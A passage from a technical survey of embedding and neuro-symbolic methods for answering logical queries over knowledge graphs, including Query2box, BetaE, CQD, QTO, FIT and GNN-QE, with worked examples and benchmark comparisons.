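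Hamilton and colleagues prove that GQE can answer every such question exactly if the vectors have about as many dimensions as the graph has entities. In the proof, each entity's vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the matrices record the stored facts, as in Neural LP, so the model is just looking up those facts. Their experiments used 128 dimensions for graphs with 97,000 and 700,000 entities, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

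One point is also an awkward way to represent many answers. On FB15k, the 2p test questions have 256 answers on average and the ip questions 594. Ren, Hu and Leskovec (2020), in *Query2box*, therefore replaced the point with a box, which has a centre and a half-width in each dimension. Every entity is still a point. Every relation has a centre and half-widths of its own, and following a relation means adding them to those of the current box. In two dimensions, with made-up numbers, the drug question works as follows:

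1. The disease t is a box of zero size at (0, 0).
2. The relation assoc has centre (1, 0.5) and half-widths (0.5, 0.25). Adding it gives a box for the proteins of t, with the same centre and half-widths.
3. Suppose interacts has the same numbers. Adding it gives a box for the drugs, with centre (2, 1) and half-widths (1, 0.5).

The final box runs from 1 to 3 in the first dimension and from 0.5 to 1.5 in the second. The distance from an entity **v** to a box **q** is

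dist(**v**; **q**) = dist_outside + α · dist_inside,

dist_outside = ‖max(**v** − **q**_max, 0) + max(**q**_min − **v**, 0)‖₁,

dist_inside = ‖**c** − min(**q**_max, max(**q**_min, **v**))‖₁.

Here **c** is the centre, **q**_min and **q**_max are the lower and upper corners, and ‖·‖₁ sums absolute values over the dimensions. The outside part measures how far the point lies beyond the edge of the box. The inside part measures the distance from the centre to the point or, if the point is outside the box, to the place on the edge nearest the point. The weight α is between 0 and 1.

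Let α be 0.02, and suppose that d2 lies at (2.5, 1.2) and d3 at (4, 1). Since d2 is inside the box, its outside distance is 0. Its inside distance is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so its total is 0.02 · 0.7 = 0.014. d3 is 1 beyond the edge, and the edge is 1 from the centre, so its total is 1 + 0.02 · 1 = 1.02. Ren, Hu and Leskovec set α to 0.2, which gives 0.14 for d2 and 1.2 for d3. With α = 1, the total is the ordinary distance to the centre, so the box has no effect. With a small α, an entity counts as a good answer anywhere in the box.

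For "and", Query2box computes a new box from the boxes of the conditions. Its centre is a weighted average of their centres, and a small attention network chooses the weights. Its half-widths are the smallest of theirs, multiplied by a learned factor between 0 and 1. Suppose p1 is at (0.8, 0.4) and p2 at (1.4, 0.7), both inside the protein box. The boxes for the drugs of p1 and of p2 then have centres (1.8, 0.9) and (2.4, 1.2), with half-widths (0.5, 0.25). With equal weights and a factor of 0.4, the result has centre (2.1, 1.05) and half-widths (0.2, 0.1), which is exactly where the two boxes overlap. The formula doesn't guarantee this, and if the boxes don't overlap at all, it still produces a box somewhere between them, although the true answer set may be empty. Ren, Hu and Leskovec considered using the true overlap and found the learned version more expressive and robust.

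Addition is also limited because it can never make a box smaller. Even if twenty proteins all interact with a single drug, the box for the drug will be at least as large as the box for the proteins.

### Why a union needs several boxes

"Or" is harder to represent with a box. In one dimension a box is an interval, so if three drugs lie in a row, any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, even if only the outer two interact with p1 or p2.

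Adding dimensions helps only slowly with representing unions. Ren, Hu and Leskovec consider M questions whose answer sets don't overlap. They prove that if a system accepts every entity within a fixed distance of one query embedding, its distance function needs a VC dimension of at least M to represent all unions of those answer sets. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family of regions can separate in every possible way. For plain boxes it is twice the number of dimensions, so it is 800 for Query2box's 400 dimensions. On FB15k, M is at least 13,365, which is close to the number of entities in the graph.

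Query2box therefore postpones the union to the last step by rewriting the question. "Drugs that interact with a protein of t or of a second disease" becomes "drugs that interact with a protein of t, or drugs that interact with a protein of the second disease". Each alternative gets its own box, and an entity's distance to the question is its distance to the nearest box. The rewriting keeps the question's meaning and also works for GQE, but a question with n separate either-or conditions can turn into 2ⁿ alternatives.

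### Training on generated questions

To generate a training question, Ren, Hu and Leskovec pick a random entity as an answer and walk backwards along stored facts until every slot in the question has a relation or a starting entity. A lookup on the training graph then finds all the answers. Training minimizes

−log σ(γ − dist(**v**; **q**)) − (1/k) · Σᵢ log σ(dist(**v**ᵢ′; **q**) − γ),

where **v** is a correct answer, the **v**ᵢ′ are k = 128 random entities that are not answers, σ is the sigmoid function, and γ is 24. This pulls correct answers to within a distance of γ and pushes the others further out. The error changes the entity points, the relation boxes and the network for "and" all at once.

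The training questions have the shapes 1p, 2p, 3p, 2i and 3i. The shapes ip, pi, 2u and up appear only in the test, to check whether the operations still work in new combinations. They do to some extent. On FB15k-237, Query2box reached a Hits@3 of 0.108 on ip and 0.205 on pi, compared with 0.083 and 0.170 for GQE, but it reached 0.324 on 2i, which was a training shape. Over all nine shapes, Query2box averaged 0.268 and GQE 0.228. The averages were 0.484 and 0.386 on FB15k, and 0.306 and 0.247 on NELL995. Doubling GQE's dimensions to match Query2box's parameter count hardly changed its results.

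Two experiments compared joint training with training on single links only. Ren, Hu and Leskovec trained a version of Query2box that averages the centres for "and", once on all five shapes and once on single links. On FB15k, training on single links made it better at single links (0.812 against 0.779) but much worse at 2p (0.262 against 0.407) and 3p (0.173 against 0.300). Hamilton and colleagues found that joint training also helped GQE on a graph of drugs, diseases and proteins, where the area under the ROC curve was 91.0 with training on whole questions and 79.2 with training on single links. The versions trained on single links do all their reasoning in vector space, so they fit the combination of pre-integration and a neural mechanism that the survey by Zhang and colleagues found empty, though they served only as baselines and did poorly.

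Box size also matters. When all questions had to share one size, the average on FB15k fell from 0.484 to 0.372. The learned sizes mostly make sense, since relations with one or two answers have the smallest boxes, but a few relations that average a single answer have very large boxes.

### Negation: BetaE and ConE

Query2box can't express "not", because the region outside a box is not itself a box. BetaE, introduced in *Beta Embeddings for Multi-Hop Logical Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (Ren and Leskovec, 2020), was the first embedding method to handle "and", "or", "not" and "there exists" together. It represents each entity and each question by a list of Beta distributions. A Beta distribution is a curve from 0 to 1 whose height at x is proportional to x^(a−1) · (1 − x)^(b−1), where a and b are positive numbers.

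BetaE uses a neural network for each relation to turn one list into another. For "and", it raises each curve to a learned weight and multiplies the results, which amounts to taking a weighted average of the a's and of the b's. For "not", it replaces a and b with 1/a and 1/b. For example, Beta(4, 4) peaks at 0.5, and its negation, Beta(0.25, 0.25), is low at 0.5 and high at both ends. Negating twice gives back the original, as it should.

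Other laws of logic also fail. The query "drugs that interact with p1 and don't interact with p1" has no answers, but with equal weights, Beta(4, 4) and Beta(0.25, 0.25) combine into Beta(2.125, 2.125). This is another hump with its peak at 0.5, so the entities closest to the original question may still rank high. *Fuzzy Logic Based Logical Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (2021) shows a related fault, where an entity's score for "not q" does not fall steadily as its score for q rises.

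BetaE can answer a question that contains "or" without rewriting it, by treating "A or B" as "not (not A and not B)". Ren and Leskovec say this works about as well as rewriting. That holds for most of their results, but for 2u questions on FB15k the MRR was 0.250, compared with 0.401 when the question was rewritten.

*ConE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) goes back to geometry and represents a set as a sector of a circle in each dimension, with an axis and an opening angle. The complement of a sector is the rest of the circle, so a 90° sector centered on 0° has a 270° complement centered on 180°. This is exact in one dimension. But ConE uses 800 dimensions and takes the complement in each one separately, so an entity that lies inside the sector in some dimensions and outside it in others belongs to neither the set nor its complement.

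The table gives the average MRR that Zhang, Wang and colleagues report. The first three columns cover the nine shapes without negation, and the last covers the five with it.

| System | A question is | FB15k | FB15k-237 | NELL995 | FB15k-237, with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQE | a point | 0.282 | 0.166 | 0.187 | not possible |
| Query2box | a box | 0.401 | 0.211 | 0.236 | not possible |
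| BetaE | Beta distributions | 0.416 | 0.209 | 0.246 | 0.054 |
| ConE | sectors | 0.498 | 0.234 | 0.272 | 0.059 |

Ren and Leskovec reported 0.201 for Query2box on FB15k-237. With larger vectors, Query2box reaches 0.211, which eliminates BetaE's lead on that graph. Both systems score very low on questions with "not", perhaps partly because these are a tenth as common as other questions in the training data. *Logic Embeddings for Complex Query Answering*, a 2021 paper whose system computes with t-norms inside the embedding, reports better results than BetaE on most query shapes that contain negation.

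The shape of the region may matter less than the table suggests. *Type-aware Embeddings for Multi-Hop Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2022) added information about entity types to several of these systems. On FB15k this raised GQE's average score from 40.1 to 56.6, slightly above the 55.4 that Query2box reached with the same addition.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also measured how closely ConE's learned operations follow real set operations. If one set contains another, it should still do so after following the same relation from both. They tested this on 8,000 random pairs of nested cones, and on average 81% of the inner cone's result lay inside the outer cone's result. For "and", the learned cone and the true overlap shared 61% of their combined area. They consider both good approximations. In Query2box, following a relation preserves containment exactly, because it adds the same numbers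 to both boxes. ConE's neural network does not guarantee this, but it produces better rankings.

### Intermediate results without names

Listing the entities inside the protein box of the drug question doesn't explain the answer, even though p1 and p2 may well be among them. The distance of d2 from the final box depends only on the vectors of t, assoc, interacts and d2, so moving p2 far away after training wouldn't change d2's score.

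Query2box is also fast because no named protein takes part in the calculation. *Exploring the Paradigm Shift from Grounding to Skolemization for Complex Query Answering* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the method to Skolemization, which in logic replaces "there exists a protein P" with a function that produces a suitable P. Skolemization avoids the exponential growth of grounding, which tries every entity as P, but it gives up strict logical equivalence. Lu and colleagues also note that methods like Query2box often score below grounding methods such as CQD on standard benchmarks. They see the usual division between neural and hybrid methods as blurred, since adding boxes is a kind of symbolic operation.

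### Answers that follow from stored facts

One would expect a system that can guess missing links to do at least as well as a lookup on answers that follow from stored facts, but Query2box does much worse. Sun, Arnold and colleagues (2020), in *Faithful Embeddings for Knowledge Base Queries*, call a query embedding faithful if it behaves like a logical engine on answers that follow from the stored facts. (For extracted rules, the word meant that the rules match the model. Here it means that the model matches the logic.)

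Query2box was trained on the full graph and tested on questions that a lookup would answer perfectly. On FB15k-237, it put an average of only 36.2% of the correct answers in the top three. Even for single facts it had seen in training, the share was 58.5%, and for ip questions it was 11.7%. The averages on FB15k and NELL995 were 43.7% and 51.1%.

Sun and colleagues suspect that models which generalize well can't store a large graph accurately unless their vectors are impractically large. Their test of this was inconclusive. Increasing the dimension from 400 to 2,000 lowered the average to 31.5%, but 2,000 is still far below the number of entities in the graph.

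Their alternative, EmQL, represents a set of entities by the weighted sum of their vectors, which marks a region of similar entities, and a count-min sketch, a compact table that records which entities are in the set. Each row has its own hash function, a fixed random assignment of entities to columns, and adding an entity increases one cell in every row. Two entities may share a cell in one row, so the system reads an entity's cell in every row and takes the smallest value. If the table has more than twice as many columns as the set has members, each row is wrong with a probability of at most one half. With 20 rows, the chance of a wrong reading is below one in a million.

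To follow a relation, EmQL searches the stored facts. Each fact has a vector built from the vectors of its relation, head and tail. EmQL retrieves the 1,000 facts closest to the current set and relation, uses the sketches to discard those with the wrong head or relation, and collects the tails of the rest into a new set. On the drug graph, a search for the proteins associated with t might retrieve both assoc(t, p1) and linked(t, p2), and the sketch for the relation would remove linked(t, p2).

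The table gives average Hits@3 on FB15k-237, in percent. For the last column, Sun and colleagues hid part of the graph.

| System | Answers that follow from stored facts | Answers that need a missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Query2box | 36.2 | 26.8 |
| EmQL | 94.2 | 35.8 |
| EmQL without sketches | 57.4 | 35.5 |

To find answers that need a missing link, EmQL drops the sketch of the final set so that similar entities can enter it. It keeps the earlier sketches and still does not name proteins as an output. EmQL beat Query2box on average, but it scored lower on single links (37.7 to 46.7) and on 2u (8.7 to 23.9). It is weak on "or" because it represents a set by one central point, which for a set like {kangaroo, ashtray} is close to neither member.

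Faithfulness also helped when Sun and colleagues used EmQL in a system that answers English questions about films. On three-step questions, the system's top answer was right 99.1% of the time with the sketches and 60.9% without them.

### Missing and false links

Query2box can find d2 because its calculation never checks whether assoc(t, p2) is in the graph, and d2 only has to lie near the final box. Training may place it there if d2 shares relations with other drugs that answer similar questions. As with a link predictor, the missing fact does some harm, because training may sample d2 as a negative example. On a graph the size of FB15k-237, this would happen less than 1% of the times the question came up. The Hits@3 scores in the experiments with hidden links are direct evidence that the approach works, though modestly.

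Query2box may tolerate a false fact for a similar reason. The box for interacts has to fit every fact of that relation, and d3's position every fact about d3. If most of these facts put d3 far from the drugs of p1, one false triple may not be enough to pull it in among them. The earlier calculation depends on this assumption, since it places d3 at (4, 1).

Joint training works against this, because d3 counts as a correct answer to the 2p question about t, the 1p question about p1, and many longer questions that pass through p1. One false fact therefore produces many false training examples. Training a link predictor on single triples would use that fact only once per pass through the data.

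The experiments on GQE, Query2box, BetaE and ConE don't settle the matter, because none of them adds false facts to the graph. Ren and Leskovec mention noisy edges as a reason not to rely on lookups, but they also warn that deliberate manipulation of a graph can degrade embedding methods. Sun and colleagues found that Query2box often ranks answers low even when stored facts support them. Most stored facts are true, so most of these low-ranked answers must be correct. EmQL has the opposite problem. As a faithful system, it has to return d3, which follows from two stored facts.

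## CQD: logic applied to a frozen link predictor

Complex Query Decomposition (CQD) answers the same kinds of questions as Query2box without training its embeddings on questions. It uses a frozen link predictor, trained on single facts, to score each condition of a question separately, then combines the scores with a t-norm. *Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors* (Arakelyan, Daza and colleagues, 2020) presents two versions built on the same frozen embeddings. One searches over named entities and the other over free vectors, so any difference between their results comes from the reasoning method.

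### Scoring each condition separately

The link predictor is ComplEx. For the drug question, CQD looks for the protein P and the drug D that maximize

φ(assoc(t, P)) ⊤ φ(interacts(P, D)),

where φ is the predictor's score for a triple, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ⊤ is the t-norm. A drug's score is the one it gets with its best protein. With the product as the t-norm, this gives the familiar scores from the running example: 0.81 for d1, 0.56 for d2 and 0.36 for d3. The 0.36 assumes that ComplEx scores the false fact interacts(p1, d3) at only 0.4, despite training on it as a positive example.

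If a question contains "or", CQD rewrites it as a list of alternatives, as Query2box does, and combines their scores with the matching fuzzy "or". CQD handles conjunctions much as a neural theorem prover does, except that a stored fact does not automatically score 1.

CQD needs far less training data because it trains only on single facts. On FB15k, it learns from about 960,000 instances, while GQE and Query2box also train on four more complex query shapes, for a total of 65 million. CQD still needs some example questions for tuning, since Arakelyan and colleagues used validation questions to choose between the product and the minimum for each query shape.

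### A free vector or a named protein

CQD-Beam, the version that uses named entities, answers the question one variable at a time. It scores every entity as a possible protein and keeps the k best. It then finds the k best drugs for each of these proteins, giving at most k² candidates. Arakelyan and colleagues tried values of k from 4 to 256. A beam that is too narrow loses answers in the same way as the filter in INS-ES. With k = 1, CQD-Beam would keep only p1, and d2 could score no more than 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09, which is less than d3's score.

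CQD-CO (for continuous optimization) treats P and D as vectors that need not belong to any entity. It adjusts both by gradient steps, usually fewer than 300, until the score of the whole question stops rising. Then it keeps the vector for P and tries each real entity in place of D.

One vector for P must therefore be used to score every drug. If the search settles on the vector of p1, the scores are 0.81 for d1, 0.09 for d2 and 0.36 for d3, so d3, a false answer, ranks above d2, a true one. A vector halfway between those of p1 and p2 would rank the drugs correctly, even though no protein has that vector. ComplEx's raw score, before the sigmoid, is linear in the vector for P, so the raw scores at the halfway point are the averages of those for p1 and p2. After the sigmoid, the three drugs would get 0.41, 0.33 and 0.18. But the search doesn't favour such a vector, because it only looks for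 the single best pair of P and D.

The table gives Hits@3 for both versions and for Query2box.

| Graph | System | Average of nine shapes | 1p | 2p | 3p | ip | pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | Query2box | 0.484 | 0.786 | 0.413 | 0.303 | 0.211 | 0.397 |
| FB15k | CQD-CO | 0.576 | 0.918 | 0.454 | 0.191 | 0.336 | 0.513 |
| FB15k | CQD-Beam | 0.680 | 0.918 | 0.779 | 0.577 | 0.375 | 0.658 |
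| FB15k-237 | Query2box | 0.268 | 0.467 | 0.240 | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.205 |
| FB15k-237 | CQD-CO | 0.272 | 0.512 | 0.213 | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.222 |
| FB15k-237 | CQD-Beam | 0.290 | 0.512 | 0.288 | 0.221 | 0.129 | 0.249 |
| NELL995 | Query2box | 0.306 | 0.555 | 0.266 | 0.233 | 0.132 | 0.212 |
| NELL995 | CQD-CO | 0.368 | 0.667 | 0.265 | 0.220 | 0.196 | 0.302 |
| NELL995 | CQD-Beam | 0.375 | 0.667 | 0.350 | 0.288 | 0.171 | 0.277 |

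The two versions score the same on 1p, 2i and 3i, which have no intermediate variable. Using named entities helps most on chains, especially on FB15k, where it triples the score on 3p. ComplEx also predicts single links best on FB15k, so the named entities it proposes there are more often right, which may explain the larger gain. CQD-CO does better on ip questions on the other two graphs and on pi questions on NELL995.

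Overall results are similar on a later set of test questions. *Answering Complex Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs via Query Computation Tree Optimization* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2022) reports an average MRR of 0.582 for CQD-Beam and 0.469 for CQD-CO on FB15k. The two methods score almost the same on FB15k-237 (0.223 and 0.218) and NELL995 (0.286 and 0.288). CQD-Beam scores higher than CQD-CO for ip queries on all three graphs.

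CQD-CO also depends more on large embeddings than CQD-Beam does. When Arakelyan and colleagues cut the embedding size from 1,000 to 100 on FB15k-237, CQD-CO fell from 0.131 to 0.076 on 3p questions, while CQD-Beam fell only from 0.219 to 0.207. Single-link accuracy fell only from 0.512 to 0.493.

Both versions beat Query2box on average, partly because their link predictor is better at single links. But on 3p questions, CQD-CO trails Query2box on all three graphs. Training on whole questions seems to help a system that reasons through several steps in vector space. Without such training, searching over named entities works better than reasoning in vector space.

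The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists CQD as joint and neural, but both versions of CQD are pre-integrated in terms of how they are trained. CQD-Beam is hybrid and CQD-CO is neural, so CQD-CO is an example of a neural, pre-integrated system, a combination for which the survey found no examples. It is a better example than the single-link versions of GQE and Query2box, which performed poorly, because it outperforms the fully trained Query2box on average.

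### Right answers by the wrong route

CQD-Beam can show which entities it used. When asked which film genres Martin Lawrence has appeared in, it listed films he had appeared in, and its seven top-ranked genres were all correct.

Another test question was which international organizations include Thomas Aquinas's country of nationality, which is Italy in the graph. CQD-Beam ranked the four correct answers first: the OECD, the European Union, NATO and the World Trade Organization. But it reached them through a different, related country. Wealthy European countries belong to many of the same organizations, so the mistake didn't affect the answers. Hits@3 and MRR can't detect such errors because they depend only on the final ranking. Nobody would notice the mistake in Query2box, since it doesn't name a country at all.

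### Scores on different scales

ComplEx learns to rank the candidates for one relation at a time, and its training does not make scores comparable across relations. This matters when a t-norm combines them. *Adapting Neural Link Predictors for Data-Efficient Complex Query Answering* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2023) uses the question of which German produced the music for the film *Constantine*. If nationality scores run from 0.1 to 0.3 and music scores from 0.5 to 0.9, the minimum is always the nationality score, so the film has no effect on the ranking. A German who scores 0.3 for nationality and 0.5 for music then ranks above the composer, who scores 0.2 and 0.9.

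The product would get this case right (0.18 against 0.15). In a conjunction, it isn't affected when one relation's scores are all too small by the same factor, but it is affected when they are all too high by the same amount, because the differences between candidates then matter less.

Their system, CQD-A, adjusts each score with

ρ(φ) = (1 + α) · φ + β,

where a small network computes α and β, in the best version from the vector of the relation alone. With α = 2 and β = 0 for nationality, the composer's scores become 0.6 and 0.9 and the other German's become 0.9 and 0.5, so the composer wins by 0.6 to 0.5. The network learns from the errors on whole questions, while ComplEx stays frozen. On FB15k-237 it adds about 4,000 trainable numbers to 13 million frozen ones. It trains only on intersections with and without "not" (2i, 3i, 2in and 3in), which have no intermediate variable and are therefore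 quick to compute.

CQD-A reached an average MRR of 0.351 across three graphs and all 14 query shapes. The previous best was 0.344, from GNN-QE, which trains its link predictor on questions. When CQD-A was trained on only 1% of the training questions (3,290), its average MRR on FB15k-237 was about 0.02 lower than with the full set.

It is less clear how much the adapter improves CQD itself. Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues compare their MRR of 0.704 with 0.582 for CQD-Beam on FB15k questions without "not". But *Rethinking Complex Queries on Knowledge Graphs with Neural Link Predictors* (Yin, Wang and Song, 2023) reports 0.685 for CQD, citing the same 2022 summary of the method. Compared with that figure, the gain is 0.019, all from 3p questions (0.579 against 0.297). On the other shapes, plain CQD does as well or slightly better. CQD-A also uses a beam of 512 to 8,192 entities, far wider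 than in the original experiments, which could account for some of the difference. The clearer benefit is that CQD-A can handle "not", unlike the original.

Arakelyan and colleagues also tried unfreezing the link predictor and training all of it on questions. On FB15k-237, this gave an MRR of 0.228 on 2i questions, compared with 0.345 for the adapter and 0.312 for the original CQD-Beam, both of which keep the link predictor frozen. They suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before.

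### Exact search with QTO

Even a wide beam can miss the best combination of entities. QTO (Query Computation Tree Optimization), by Bai, Lv and colleagues, always finds it if the question is a tree. Suppose the drug question had a third step, to the companies that make each drug. The best path to a company through d2 must contain the best path to d2, because a product never falls when one of its factors rises. So QTO needs to keep only the score of the best path so far for each entity.

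The calculation resembles Neural LP's matrix products, except that QTO takes the maximum over paths and Neural LP sums over them. Once the scores are complete, a backward pass retrieves the protein on the best path to any drug, whereas CQD-Beam can explain only the answers its beam reaches.

QTO fills its matrices before anyone asks a question. It converts ComplEx's raw scores for a head entity and a relation into shares that add up to 1, and multiplies them by the number of tail entities the graph already stores for that pair, or by 1 if there are none. A disease with five known proteins thus has a total of 5 to distribute, since several proteins can be correct at once. The last step is

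r(h, t) = 1 if the graph stores the triple, and otherwise the smaller of the calculated score and 0.9999.

FB15k-237 has 14,505 entities and 237 relations, so the full matrices would have about 50 billion entries. QTO sets entries below 0.0002 to zero, which leaves about 1% nonzero. Of the true triples that the benchmark hides, 99.1% still have a score above zero, and their average score is 0.19. False triples average 0.00001. Preparing the matrices took 7 minutes for FB15k-237 and 7 hours for NELL995, which has about four times as many entities. Afterwards, QTO answered a 2p question in 7.6 milliseconds, compared with 24.8 for CQD.

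Such small scores cause problems for questions with "not". A hidden true fact with a score of 0.19 gets 1 − 0.19 = 0.81 when negated, which hardly counts against a wrong answer. For these questions, QTO therefore multiplies the matrices by a constant, 3 on FB15k-237, which lowers the 0.81 to 0.43. This is another form of calibration, but the constant is chosen by testing values on validation questions rather than learned by gradient descent.

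The backward pass also shows how common the Thomas Aquinas problem is. Bai and colleagues checked QTO's intermediate entities against the full graph of FB15k-237. When QTO ranked a correct 2p answer first, the intermediate entity was right 88.6% of the time. The figure was 65.7% over all correct 2p answers and 56.7% over all correct 3p answers. QTO's explanations are therefore mostly sound for its top-ranked answers, but it often reaches lower-ranked correct answers through a wrong intermediate entity. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the full graph is incomplete.

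### Loops and several unknowns

QTO handles only tree-shaped questions, so it can't answer those whose conditions form a loop. Yin, Wang and Song give the example of finding people who teach at the Japanese university they graduated from. Their system, FIT (Fuzzy Inference with Truth values), shrinks the question step by step, removing known entities and variables at the end of a branch and passing their scores on to what remains. When only a loop is left, it picks one variable and tries every candidate with a score of 1, plus the ten best of the others.

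FIT averaged an MRR of 0.648 on FB15k across ten new query shapes, many of them with loops or several conditions between the same two variables. QTO, which answered the closest tree-shaped versions of the queries, averaged 0.534, and CQD averaged 0.282. On FB15k-237 the scores were lower and closer together, with FIT at 0.239, QTO at 0.218 and CQD at 0.163.

FIT also fine-tunes the link predictor on simple questions, so it is jointly trained, but it avoids the damage that CQD suffered. The tuning takes at most 5,000 steps at a low learning rate, and accuracy on single links barely changes (0.467 on FB15k-237, the same as for CQD).

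The table gives the average MRR on the nine standard shapes without "not".

| System | FB15k | FB15k-237 | NELL995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQD-Beam, as listed by Bai and colleagues | 0.582 | 0.223 | 0.286 |
| CQD, as listed by Yin and colleagues | 0.685 | 0.253 | 0.318 |
| CQD-A | 0.704 | 0.257 | 0.323 |
| FIT | 0.725 | 0.274 | 0.334 |
| QTO | 0.740 | 0.335 | 0.329 |

Yin and colleagues prove that FIT and QTO give the same results on ordinary tree-shaped questions if they start from the same scores, and they confirm this on FB15k-237. FIT uses CQD's link predictor, so its gain of about 0.02 to 0.04 over the higher CQD figures comes from exact search and light tuning. QTO's further lead on FB15k-237 probably comes from its differently trained ComplEx. That lead is large for a model that scores only 0.023 higher on single links, but errors on single links multiply along a chain, and most of the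 gap is on questions with intermediate variables.

Recent work extends the search to questions that ask for several entities at once, such as all pairs of a protein of t and a drug that interacts with it. A graph the size of FB15k-237 has about 210 million possible pairs and 3 trillion triples of entities. Ranking the proteins and drugs separately takes less computation, but it does not distinguish the correct pairs (p1, d1) and (p2, d2) from the wrong pair (p1, d2). *Neural Scalable Symbolic Search Framework for Complex Logical Queries* (Fei, Yin et al., 2026) introduces NS3, which combines the best candidates from the separate rankings into about 8,000 pairs and then searches over these as if each pair were a single entity. For questions with three unknowns, it merges the unknowns one at a time.

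On fourteen query shapes with two or three unknowns, NS3 reached an average Hits@10 of 17.6% on FB15k-237 and 47.2% on FB15k, compared with 6.4% and 14.1% for FIT. Much of the gap arises because FIT had to rank each unknown separately, which makes it unsuited to the task. Like every filter, NS3 also gives a score of 0 to a correct pair that misses the short list.

### Giving stored facts a score of 1

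QTO's rule that a stored triple scores 1 also guarantees that, on questions without "not", every answer that follows from stored facts scores exactly 1 and every other answer scores less. QTO therefore never does worse than a lookup on these questions. CQD has no such guarantee. In tests by Bai and colleagues on FB15k-237, it ranked first only 45.7% of the answers that follow from stored facts, and only 78.2% even when the question asked for a single stored fact. The guarantee fails for questions with "not", because an absent fact that the predictor predicts to be likely lowers the score. Yin and colleagues measured an MRR of 0.65 to 0.91 for FIT on such questions, although Bai and colleagues report perfect results for QTO.

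FIT treats stored facts the same way when it answers questions, although Yin and colleagues describe modern knowledge graphs as noisy as well as incomplete. On the drug question, if absent facts keep their scores from the running example, the false answer d3 ties with d1 at 1, and d2 scores 0.7.

The rule should still help with most answers that, like d2, need only one missing link. CQD-Hybrid, a later variant, applies the same idea to CQD. On a real graph, however, d2 would usually be at a larger disadvantage. Hidden true facts score 0.19 on average on FB15k-237, so an answer that depends on one would score about that much, while the false answers it competes with score 1.

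A method for explaining CQD's answers makes it possible to see how much each condition contributes. Abbasi and Heindorf (2025), in *CQD-SHAP*, answer a question several times, using the link predictor for some conditions and a plain lookup for the others, and record how the rank of an answer changes. A condition's contribution is the average number of places the answer gains when the predictor replaces the lookup for that condition. For d2, ranked among the three drugs, the results are:

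- With a lookup for both conditions, d2 comes third.
- With the predictor only for assoc, the scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, and d2 still comes third.
- With the predictor only for interacts, d2 scores 0.1 and comes third.
- With the predictor for both, d2 comes second.

Each of the two conditions contributes half a place to the gain. Predicting the missing fact doesn't rank d2 above d3 unless the system also treats the stored fact interacts(p1, d3) as uncertain.

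Letting the predictor overrule the graph has its own risks. Abbasi and Heindorf give the example of asking which drugs are prescribed for diabetes and also cause kidney toxicity. If insulin ranks high, the method might show that the first condition raised it 10 places and the second 450, so a user could see that a doubtful prediction about toxicity is responsible for the high rank.

In a query with "not", trusting a false fact removes correct answers. If someone asks which of a company's drugs do not interact with p1, and d3 is one of the company's drugs, d3 is a correct answer. QTO gives the false fact that d3 interacts with p1 a score of 1, so d3 scores 1 − 1 = 0 as an answer. With CQD-A, d3 would score 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 if the adapter left the predictor's 0.4 unchanged.

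Every step of QTO is differentiable, so training could adjust the matrices. Bai and colleagues advise against this because training would push the entries for stored facts towards 1 and all others towards 0. It would therefore push the entries for the false stored facts towards 1 too. They suggest learning the conversion from raw scores to probabilities instead, but this can't lower the score of d3 as long as the rule for stored facts applies afterwards.

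Many applications need a set of answers rather than a ranking, as *Approximate Knowledge Graph Query Answering* (van Bakel, Aleksiev and colleagues, 2021) points out, so they need a cut-off score. With CQD's scores for the drug question, any cut-off between 0.36 and 0.56 returns exactly d1 and d2. With QTO's scores, every cut-off that returns d2 also returns d3.

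## GNN-QE and UltraQuery: training the link predictor through the logic

CQD and QTO use a link predictor trained only on single facts, and CQD-A corrects that predictor's scores without changing the predictor. GNN-QE (Graph Neural Network Query Executor) trains the predictor itself on complex questions. Zhu, Galkin and colleagues (*Neural-Symbolic Models for Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs*, 2022) replaced ComplEx with a graph neural network that follows a relation from many entities at once. The network takes a fuzzy set of entities as input and returns another.

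### One relation step

To follow a relation from a fuzzy set, the network first gives every entity v the vector

**h**ᵥ = xᵥ · **q**,

where **q** is a learned vector for the relation in the question and xᵥ is the entity's degree of membership in the set. Entities outside the set start at zero. In each of four rounds, every entity then combines the messages that reach it along its arrows. An arrow of relation r that starts at entity z carries the message

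**h**_z ⊙ (W_r **q** + **b**_r),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number, and training sets the matrix W_r and the vector **b**_r. The factor in brackets depends on both the relation of the arrow and the relation in the question, so the network can learn that a linked arrow is good evidence for assoc and poor evidence for other relations. Messages also travel backwards along arrows. After the last round, a small network and a sigmoid turn each entity's vector into a score between 0 and 1.

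This design comes from NBFNet, a 2021 link predictor that starts from a single entity. One run of NBFNet takes time proportional to the number of entities plus the number of facts, while scoring every pair of input and output entities would take time proportional to the square of the number of entities.

Only the relation steps need training. For "and", "or" and "not", GNN-QE applies product logic to each entity's scores.

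### A 2p and a 2i question

For the drug question, assoc(t, P) ∧ interacts(P, D), GNN-QE runs the network twice. The scores here are invented:

1. The input set contains only t, with a score of 1. The network places the vector of assoc on t and passes messages. The protein p1 receives one along its assoc arrow and p2 one along its linked arrow. Suppose p1 scores 0.9, p2 scores 0.7 and everything else 0.1.
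2. The network places the vector of interacts on every entity, multiplied by these scores, and passes messages again. Suppose d1 and d3 score 0.8 and d2 scores 0.6.

GNN-QE finds d2, which a lookup misses, but it must give d1 and d3 the same score however it is trained. The network has no vectors for individual entities, so it, like weighted rules, can't distinguish two drugs in equivalent positions in the graph.

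The second run of the network does what CQD does with a t-norm, which joins the two links, and a maximum, which picks the best protein. GNN-QE needs product logic only where branches meet, as in the 2i question of which proteins have both an assoc and a linked arrow from t. The network runs once for each condition. If assoc gives p1 0.9 and p2 0.7, and linked gives p1 0.1 and p2 0.9, the products are 0.09 and 0.63, so p2 correctly ranks first. A lookup would return nothing because assoc(t, p2) is missing.

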